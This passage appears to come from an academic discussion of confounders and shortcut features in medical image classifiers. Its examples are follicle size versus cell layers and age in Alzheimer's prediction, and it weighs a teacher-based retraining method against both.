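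Delzer and Bender call size a confounder and say that it isn't a valid criterion. Yet follicles presumably get larger because they grow, which would make size a natural effect of what the label names, like the edge of a collapsed lung. But the experts' definition uses cell layers, so a network relying on size will misjudge large resting follicles and small growing ones. That is a good reason to reject size if the laboratory needs each follicle classified by the definition. If it needs only a rough count, and the relation between size and stage stays the same, size might be acceptable.

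With a teacher, nobody has to name the unwanted attribute in advance, but the teacher still has to decide what the label means. If an edit enlarges a resting follicle, an expert who counts cell layers will reject the change, while one who judges by size may accept it.

The method could also reduce a network's reliance on a useful attribute. Suppose an edit makes a healthy brain scan look older without adding any sign of Alzheimer's disease, and the network now predicts the disease. A teacher who judges the scan correctly will say the brain is healthy, and retraining will make the network less sensitive to age. But age is a real risk factor, and *No Fair Lunch* includes it among its fair examples. The teacher judges whether the edited brain has the disease, but it may be more useful to estimate how likely a person with such a scan is to have it.
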